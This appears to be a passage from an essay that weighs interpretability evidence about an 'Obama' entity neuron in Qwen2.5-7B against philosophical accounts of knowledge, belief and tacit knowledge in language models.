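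The result depends heavily on which maps the researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any map is allowed, any procedure fits any network that meets five conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, no layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must be able to produce every output. The network must also have room for the procedure's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

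The proof assumes that no two inputs lead to the same state, so each state identifies its input. A sufficiently complex map can then use the state to work out what the procedure would do next and choose a replacement state that produces the required output. Because the map itself works out the procedure's next step, the network could be following almost any procedure.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used Makelov and colleagues' task, in which a model names the recipient of a gift. With a complex learned map, the procedure perfectly fitted language models with random weights, although these models could not do the task and so failed the fifth condition. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map fitted nearly perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The fit of a linear map followed the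 model's progress more closely. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they can't formally justify preferring the linear map.

The theorem does not cover whether a map learned from some examples will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Requiring a map to work on new names therefore gives researchers some protection against a trivial fit.

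This theorem does little to undermine the entity-cell result. Yona and colleagues used the network's own neurons and trained no map. That corresponds to the most restrictive option that Sutter and colleagues tested, which generally had the worst fit. Holding out names would make no sense because each name has its own neuron, but the study did hold out questions.

The greater danger is that researchers might respond to the weak results in Llama and Mistral by trying more and more flexible methods until they find an "Obama variable". A flexible enough method would almost certainly find one, but the finding would reveal very little about how Llama recalls facts.

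### The claim restated

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating (the *estimand*) and which explanations fit their evidence equally well. They divide evidence into three levels: what occurs together, what changes after an intervention, and what would have happened to a particular output if the internal state had been different. A common mistake is to collect evidence at one level and draw a conclusion at a higher one. For instance, they say that steering a model with a vector identifies a "control handle", and that researchers need more evidence to say that the model represents the concept.

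They also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half to say more than the evidence supports. That figure is uncertain because language models did the annotation, and when seven of them repeated it, the share they flagged ranged from 34 to 66 percent. Joshi and colleagues' scheme also isn't quite consistent about the crucial verb, "encodes". Their annotation guide puts it at the highest level, while their checklist for researchers puts it at the lowest.

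They may also be too pessimistic about the third level, where they consider most claims unverifiable without extra supervision. A language model's next-token probabilities depend only on the prompt and the weights, so an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the Obama neuron and see exactly what difference it makes to that answer. It is much harder to show that no other neuron could have had the same effect, or that the change concerned Obama himself and not his name.

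Still, their checklist is useful for the entity-cell study. The estimand in the main experiment is the difference between two success rates on known-answer questions:

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid \text{right neuron set}) - \Pr(\text{success}\mid \text{averaged state alone}) = 63.3\% - 1.8\% = 61.5 \text{ points}$$

| Item | Entity-cell study |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | The first token of a correct answer is among the five likeliest |
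| Kind of evidence | Intervention, at the best of nine strengths |
| Claim that this supports | Many of the selected neurons are causal handles on answers about their entities |
| What the experimenters varied | The entity and the model; in the search alone, the spelling of three names |
| What the evidence leaves undecided | Whether the neuron responds to a name or a person; whether it works as a trigger, an address or a record; whether other neurons could do the same |
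| Where the figure applies | Qwen2.5-7B, and popular entities whose neurons passed the checks |

In their abstract, Yona and colleagues go further and suggest that the neurons "encode canonical entity identity". Their evidence is that they repeated the search with other spellings, aliases and scripts, which records activations without intervening. By the annotation guide's standard, the claim is two levels above what this evidence supports. They could strengthen the evidence by injecting the neuron that the search finds for "Paris" in another script and checking whether it restores answers about the city. To support the claim fully, they would also need to show that the neurons stay inactive for namesakes, and that when the model confuses two entities, it does so because the wrong neuron is active.

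## When a model counts as knowing an entity

If the Obama neuron represents Barack Obama, at least in the minimal way that a library slip represents a reader's request, that would not settle whether Qwen2.5-7B knows anything about him. To know whom he married, something must be able to be right or wrong about his marriage, and a part of a model can represent him without having that ability.

The answers in the injection runs are not good examples of knowledge. The prompt asks for the spouse of X, and X is nobody, so "Michelle" is not a true answer. Yona and colleagues score it as correct because they know they have switched on Obama's neuron. If they had injected the same neuron into a question about Donald Trump and got "Michelle", the answer would have been false. Injection can at most be evidence of what the model knows when the prompt does name Obama. How good that evidence is depends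 on what knowing requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Five definitions of knowing a fact

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. All five concern knowing that some statement *p* is true, for example that Obama is married to Michelle.

The simplest definition, which the philosopher Crispin Sartwell defends, is that knowledge is true belief. A model believes *p* if it has high confidence in *p* compared with the alternatives. To exclude lucky guesses, Sartwell requires beliefs to fit together, so Fierro and colleagues use a stronger notion, belief⁺:

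$$M \text{ believes}^{+}\ p \iff \begin{cases} M \text{ believes } p\\ M \text{ believes every } q \text{ that follows from } p\\ M \text{ believes nothing that implies } \neg p \end{cases}$$

They tested this definition on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs, which implies that platypuses are not mammals, so by this definition it doesn't know that they are. That seems harsh, since people often say that mammals don't lay eggs while knowing about the exception. The second condition is harsher still, because infinitely many statements follow from any statement and nobody believes them all.

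The entity-cell study doesn't establish belief even in the weaker sense. Under pass@5, a question can count as a known-answer question even if the model ranks the correct answer fifth, so the model may not be highly confident in that answer.

Another definition requires a justification as well as a true belief. Fierro and colleagues count a model as justified if its inference is at least partly interpretable, for instance if the model can give a sound rationale or researchers can trace the answer to training text that states it. An interpretable neuron does not justify an answer, because an explanation of how the answer arises is not a reason to think it true. For example, a brain scan that showed how a student retrieves the date of a battle would not be a reason to believe the date.

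Fierro and colleagues attribute this definition to Robert Nozick, who is better known for a different condition: the person would not believe *p* if *p* were false. The handle meets that condition quite well. If Obama had married someone else, the training text would have contained another name, and switching on the neuron would presumably have restored that one. But the model's answer to the ordinary question would have changed too, so the handle meets the condition because of the training, not because of the neuron.

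Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge is basic, so we can't analyse it as belief plus further conditions. Fierro and colleagues translate this to mean that a model knows *p* when *p* is in its "knowledge bank". If the bank includes everything the model outputs, the model counts as knowing even its false outputs. If the bank is a separate component, somebody has to find it, and in 2024 Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had. Entity cells are not that component if they only give access to facts stored elsewhere. It is also doubtful that Williamson's view requires a bank, since knowledge could be basic without being in one place.

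For Linda Zagzebski, knowledge is belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue. In one of her examples, a judge follows every proper procedure but convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps him for the real killer, so the right person is punished, but not because of the judge's virtue. Fierro and colleagues say that a model's belief must be "motivated only by truthfulness", a condition that is hard to apply to a network. More practically, they suggest using interpretability to distinguish recalling a fact from guessing it.

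The averaged state alone restored almost none of the answers, while the right neuron restored most of them. This suggests that the model can recall facts by a route specific to the entity. It is less certain that the model uses this route when the prompt names the entity.

The last definition comes from J. L. Austin, for whom knowledge enables a person to make other correct and relevant statements. Someone who knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should usually also be right about the league he plays in and the city he lives in. Fierro and colleagues' version requires the model to believe relevant consequences with a high probability, such as

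$$P(M \text{ believes } q \mid p \Rightarrow q) > 0.95$$

The platypus answers pass because the statement that mammals don't lay eggs is nearly always right. This definition suits an entity handle best, since such a handle is meant to bring back many related facts. But two questions per entity are too few to estimate a rate of 95 percent. A model would have to answer 59 relevant questions correctly in a row before a standard statistical test could rule out a lower rate.

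### What philosophers and computer scientists accept

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom 50.4 percent described themselves as philosophers and 36.2 percent as computer scientists. The respondents rated a statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and 4 and 5 as agreement.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
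|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11 percent of the philosophers said yes and 54 percent said no. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34 percent saying yes and 31 percent no. In both groups, more people thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24 percent of philosophers and 55 percent of computer scientists). Only 22 percent of philosophers and 7 percent of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can have knowledge, although some respondents may have been thinking of animals.

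The researchers recruited these small groups of volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts. The difference between 34 and 31 percent of the computer scientists is about one person. The survey also used informal wordings. It presented true belief without the condition about consequences, and it described Austin's view with the word "useful", which Fierro and colleagues think may have misled people. The answers about models "now" date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of opinion today.

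The two definitions of knowledge that both groups tended to accept, justification and virtue, concern how a belief comes about. A correct answer is little evidence of that, so people who hold these views have a reason to look inside the model. They need to find a link to good evidence or a reliable process, and a neuron that restores the answer is only a small part of that.

### Tacit knowledge

A single neuron could matter most on the tacit knowledge account, because tacit knowledge depends on how a system's parts are arranged. The standard example is grammar. English speakers follow rules that most of them couldn't state, and Noam Chomsky explained this by attributing tacit knowledge of the rules to them. W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, so if a speaker can't state any of them, it is unclear what makes one set the right one.

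Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, and it knows the rule explicitly if the rule is written down inside it, as in a database. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and every cat has both pointed ears and slit pupils. The network conforms to both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, but it tacitly knows whichever rule matches how its parts produce the answers.

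Davies sets three constraints.

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences clearly do.
- **Causal systematicity.** When several steps from input to output share a pattern in meaning, a single mechanism must be responsible for all of them. Davies calls it a "causal common factor".
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that share the pattern must also share an internal property that sets the common mechanism going. "Syntactic" here refers to physical form, not to grammar.

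Budding illustrates this with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might use one mechanism to complete every sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", or it might have memorised each sentence separately. Its answers could be identical in both cases. But disturbing a shared mechanism changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while disturbing one memorised link changes only one. Researchers can therefore use interventions to choose between rules that fit the same behaviour, which Quine thought was impossible from behaviour alone.

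Davies argued that networks with distributed representations cannot have tacit knowledge because they lack syntactic structure. In such a network, a pattern across many units stands for coffee, and this pattern differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no exact property, nothing ensures that they set off the same mechanism.

Budding replies that an exact match is unnecessary. Language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in their internal space, which is enough for them to process those inputs similarly. As evidence that similar inputs share mechanisms, Budding cites experiments with ROME, where an edit to one fact usually changed the answers to reworded prompts and left most unrelated answers alone. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to reworded prompts or affected other facts.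 They also worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact, and a common factor might be spread over several layers.

The weakened constraint seems to do very little by itself. Paris and Berlin are probably also close together in a model's internal space because both are European capitals, but the model must treat them differently. Closeness doesn't show which inputs share a mechanism. Only interventions can show that, and they test causal systematicity directly.

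Davies's objection may also be less serious for transformers than either of them suggests. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the vector with which a word enters the model carries no information about the words around it. "Coffee" therefore starts with the same vector in both phrases, apart from the information about position that some models add. The harder cases are different expressions for the same thing that share no tokens, such as "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

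Entity cells could help Davies's account in those cases. The search found the same top neuron, in layer 2, for both names of the FBI. If that neuron is strongly active on both names but not on those of other agencies, it is almost exactly the kind of shared property Davies wanted, and the constraint doesn't need to be weakened.

### One cause behind several answers

The best argument that the Obama neuron matters extends this idea to facts. Questions about Obama's wife, party and birthplace all concern him. If switching on one neuron restored all three answers and suppressing it removed them, the answers would seem to have the common cause that Davies requires, and the model would have done more than memorise three unrelated strings of words.

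Even if this were true, it is not obvious what the model would tacitly know. Suppose a system must answer the same ten questions about each of ten people. It could store 100 separate answers, or have one part for each person and one for each question, 20 in all. Gareth Evans, who wrote about tacit knowledge before Davies, used a similar example of ten names and ten predicates that combine into 100 sentences. A speaker who knows the meanings of the 20 words can work out the meanings of all 100 sentences.

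Facts about people don't combine in this way. Nobody can work out whom Obama married from who he is and what marriage is. The system has to learn all 100 answers, even if the questions pass through only 20 shared parts. A neuron shared by every question about Obama could therefore give the model tacit knowledge that all these questions, and the different forms of his name, concern the same person. Unless the vector it writes already contained the facts, the neuron wouldn't give the model tacit knowledge that he married Michelle, because it does the same thing when the answer is Hawaii.

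The current data don't establish even the more modest claim. The prompts about Obama's party and birthplace come from the experiment in which Yona and colleagues trained a vector to change the name of his wife. They don't report injecting his neuron into questions about either. No entity in the main experiment had more than two known-answer questions. The suppression result for Obama is a single score, so it doesn't show whether several answers failed together.

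Budding takes two measures, generalisation and specificity, from the editing experiments. Asking the ten questions about Obama with the neuron switched on would test generalisation, and suppressing it while asking about similar people would test specificity. Good results on both are necessary because a part that all recall depends on would generalise perfectly without being specific to any one person.

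Misspellings could provide a more natural test. Suppose the neuron is active on only half of a set of badly misspelt versions of "Barack Obama", and the model answers each of the three questions correctly for half of the spellings. If the answers depended on separate causes that failed independently, the model would get all three right for one spelling in eight. If all three answers depended on the neuron, the model would get all three right for about half the spellings, the ones on which the neuron was active.

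A bad misspelling might also damage every route to the answers at once. The experimenter should therefore take the spellings that left the neuron inactive and raise its activation to the level that the correct name produces. If all three answers returned together, and raising an unrelated neuron did not restore them, that would be strong evidence of a common cause. This test would also avoid the artificial X prompt.

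Even a good result would not settle whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge, a question Budding mentions and sets aside. One objection is that a belief can be used for many purposes, while a tacit state such as a rule of grammar serves only a few. Researchers could therefore test whether the model also uses the Obama neuron outside question answering, for example to translate a sentence about Obama, write a short biography of him, or decide whether "the 44th president" and "Michelle's husband" refer to the same man. The more of these tasks depend on the neuron, the weaker the objection.

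### Four standards for belief

Most of the definitions above require belief, so we need to know what a belief would be in a network. Economists can measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model can't receive a payoff. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in choosing its output. They set four standards for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

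The Obama neuron can't be such a tag. Its activation at his name is identical in "Barack Obama is married to Michelle" and "Barack Obama is married to Melania", because the model has not yet processed the last word. The standards can only apply to something larger, such as the neuron together with the answers it gives access to.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy alone can't identify beliefs, because truth coincides with other properties in any practical set of test sentences. Most settled truths, for instance, are also easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that seemed to detect true sentences. When they added sentences with "not", the probes' accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The entity cells do moderately well on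 this criterion, with 69 of 109 answers restored, all on questions that the model could already answer.

*Coherence* requires consistent results across logically related sentences and across different wordings. A model that represents the cup as to the right of the dog should also represent the dog as to the left of the cup. For an entity cell, one could test whether injection makes the model accept "X is married to Michelle" and reject "X is not married to Michelle". Yona and colleagues report no such test, so coherence can't be assessed from their results.

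*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. Entity cells do poorly if the method must read from a single place in the model, since almost every entity has a different neuron. But Herrmann and Levinstein allow more complicated methods, provided that researchers know where to look. The search gives a rule for finding each neuron, and in Qwen2.5-7B most of the cells it found passed the automated checks, for people as well as for locations and titles. The result is moderate in Qwen and poor in Llama and Mistral. Researchers don't yet know whether one neuron works across many subjects within a single person's life.

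*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If an experimenter changed the internal tag on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the advice should get worse. Entity cells do better on this standard than on the others because the interventions clearly change answers, but the evidence covers only direct questions. A better test would be a practical question, such as which first name to write on an envelope for X's wife.

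Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. Entity cells would largely meet that requirement, since further training left nearly all of them in place.

### Knowing without confidence

A model might fail these standards and still know things, if knowledge doesn't require belief. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a French Canadian named Jean who insists he knows no English history. In a quiz, Jean correctly answers that Elizabeth I died in 1603, and he gets some other dates right too. He thinks he is guessing, but he once learned these dates and has forgotten doing so. Radford concludes that Jean knows the date although he isn't sure of it and doesn't believe he knows it.

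Other philosophers reply that Jean does believe the date without realising it, or that he doesn't know it. If Radford is right, low confidence doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge. A model could then count as knowing facts that it seems to have stored but rarely gives when asked. As with Jean, the information comes from earlier learning, and a pattern of right answers makes luck an unlikely explanation.

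Radford's case gives weaker support for treating success at pass@5 as knowledge, because Jean offers only one date. If he had listed five and one of them had been 1603, we would be much less inclined to say that he knew when Elizabeth died. Jean also understands whom the question is about, whereas in the injection experiment the experimenters decide that X is Obama.

Jean can at least tell us that he is unsure. It is less clear that a model's statements express any attitude of its own. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." Both halves can be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert them together. The models mostly recognised that such sentences are odd, and they were more willing to accept them from someone who was only reading aloud. But their judgements about what a listener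 should infer didn't match their judgements about what a speaker would say. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the oddness as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. So a model's statement that Obama is married to Michelle is, on its own, weak evidence that the model believes it.

### Concepts, abilities and minds

Some philosophers avoid a yes-or-no answer by distinguishing levels or kinds of knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing through one internal feature. It understands the state of the world if it also learns factual connections between features, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball. It has principled understanding if it finds a rule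 that unifies many facts, so it no longer has to memorise each one.

Their main example of a concept is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It was active on descriptions in several languages and on pictures, and it reached its highest activations only when the bridge was present. When researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

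An entity cell is a candidate for the same level. Some of the evidence is the same, since the search finds the same neuron for different forms of a few names, but Yona and colleagues report no comparable check that the neuron stays inactive for everything else. The link from Obama to Michelle belongs to the next level up. Injection shows that Qwen2.5-7B contains some such link, but not whether it is more than an association between words. Beckmann and Queloz stress that simple and sophisticated mechanisms operate side by side in the same model, so both kinds may contribute to the answer. An entity cell is no evidence of the highest level, because Obama's marriage doesn't follow from any principle.

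In *From task structures to world models* (2023), Yildirim and L. A. Paul say that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities, including abilities with language. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have, and ask how much a model's abilities depend on a world model, a structured internal picture of how things are. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B has some instrumental knowledge of Obama because it can answer questions about him, whether or not anyone has found the neuron.

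The neuron could also matter to whether the knowledge is worldly. A structured world model would presumably represent Obama once and connect him to his wife, his party and his birthplace. An entity cell might be part of such a structure, or it might be a shortcut that training created because so much text mentions him. Yildirim and Paul suggest that models may balance the resources world models require against the need to do common tasks, so a shortcut for a famous person would not be surprising.

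Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They take five conditions from theories of representation. Internal states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, share a structure with what they represent, and have acquired their role through a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. One of their examples is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read each square of the board from the model's internal state with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

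The Obama neuron is good evidence for the second condition and partial evidence for the first. It provides no evidence about reasoning or shared structure, and its link to selection still rests on a guess about how training produced it. Goldstein and Levinstein also think beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. If they are right, and if knowledge requires belief, no experiment on a single neuron can settle whether the model knows anything.

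A sceptic can accept all the experimental results and still deny that models know anything. The 2025 paper *The Polite Liar* holds that models only produce outputs that resemble knowledge. Murray Shanahan similarly argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans still keep track of the truth about many things, partly because doing so helps them reproduce.

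The reply rebuts the claim that a system trained on prediction *couldn't* know anything, but it doesn't show that any model does. The neuron isn't much evidence of this either. It counts against the crude view that the model only matches surrounding words, since an internal state specific to Obama can change the answer while the words stay the same. But a more careful sceptic would say that the experiment shows how the model comes to output "Michelle", which was never in dispute.

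### The neuron, the network and the chatbot

Some of this disagreement comes from being unclear about what is supposed to have the knowledge. The neuron is the least plausible candidate, because it multiplies one fixed vector by one number and can't answer a question or be wrong about whom Obama married.

The network is a better candidate. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish its activations, which last only while it processes a text, from its weights, which permanently encode what it has learned. This distinction fits the ordinary idea that people know things while they are asleep or thinking about something else. If Qwen2.5-7B knows about Obama, it knows about him even when nobody is running it and neuron 10,941 has no activation. Switching the neuron on may make the network use this knowledge but doesn't create it.

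In the injection experiment, the network doesn't produce the answer alone. A normal prompt names the person, and the network has to recognise the name. In the X prompt, the experimenters identify the person by choosing the neuron. If they get the credit for identifying Obama, the network contributes only the fact that fits the question. That is still a real contribution, but a smaller one than answering a question about Obama unaided.

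A deployed chatbot is a third candidate, and its knowledge can differ from the network's. A chatbot with a search tool can correctly name a mayor who took office yesterday, although the weights contain nothing about the election. Another might refuse to discuss a private person even though its network stores many facts about them. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation are primarily about the network, and questions about action primarily about the chatbot. Knowledge seems to involve both representation and action, so a claim that "the model knows Obama" should specify whether "the model" means the network or the chatbot. The entity-cell study is evidence about networks, mostly about a base model that Alibaba had not yet trained to act as an assistant.

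The table sets out what each account requires and what the handle contributes to it.

| Account | What it demands | What the handle supplies |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | A true statement, high confidence, and agreement with everything else the model believes | Little: pass@5 does not show high confidence, and nobody tested consequences |
| Justified true belief | A good reason or source for the belief | An explanation of the answer, but no reason to think it true |
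| Knowledge as basic | On Fierro and colleagues' version, a place in a knowledge bank | Possibly access to stored facts, but no bank |
| Intellectual virtue | A true belief that comes from a process aimed at truth | Some evidence of recall instead of guessing |
| Correct predictions | Success on most relevant consequences | A suitable tool for testing this, with at most two known answers per entity so far |
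| Tacit knowledge | One mechanism behind all answers that share a pattern | A good candidate for the mechanism, not yet tested across many relations |
| Standards for belief | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use | Good but narrow evidence of use, moderate accuracy, mixed uniformity, no test of coherence |
| Radford's examinee | Earlier learning that produces right answers, even without confidence | Evidence that the answer comes from earlier learning |
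| Levels of understanding | A concept, then facts that link concepts, then principles | A candidate for a concept and a sign of some link to facts |
| Instrumental knowledge | The ability to do the task | Nothing extra: the model could already answer |
| Minds | Internal representations and stable dispositions to act | Evidence that an internal state affects behaviour |
| The sceptic's view | More than knowledge-like outputs | A cause of such outputs |
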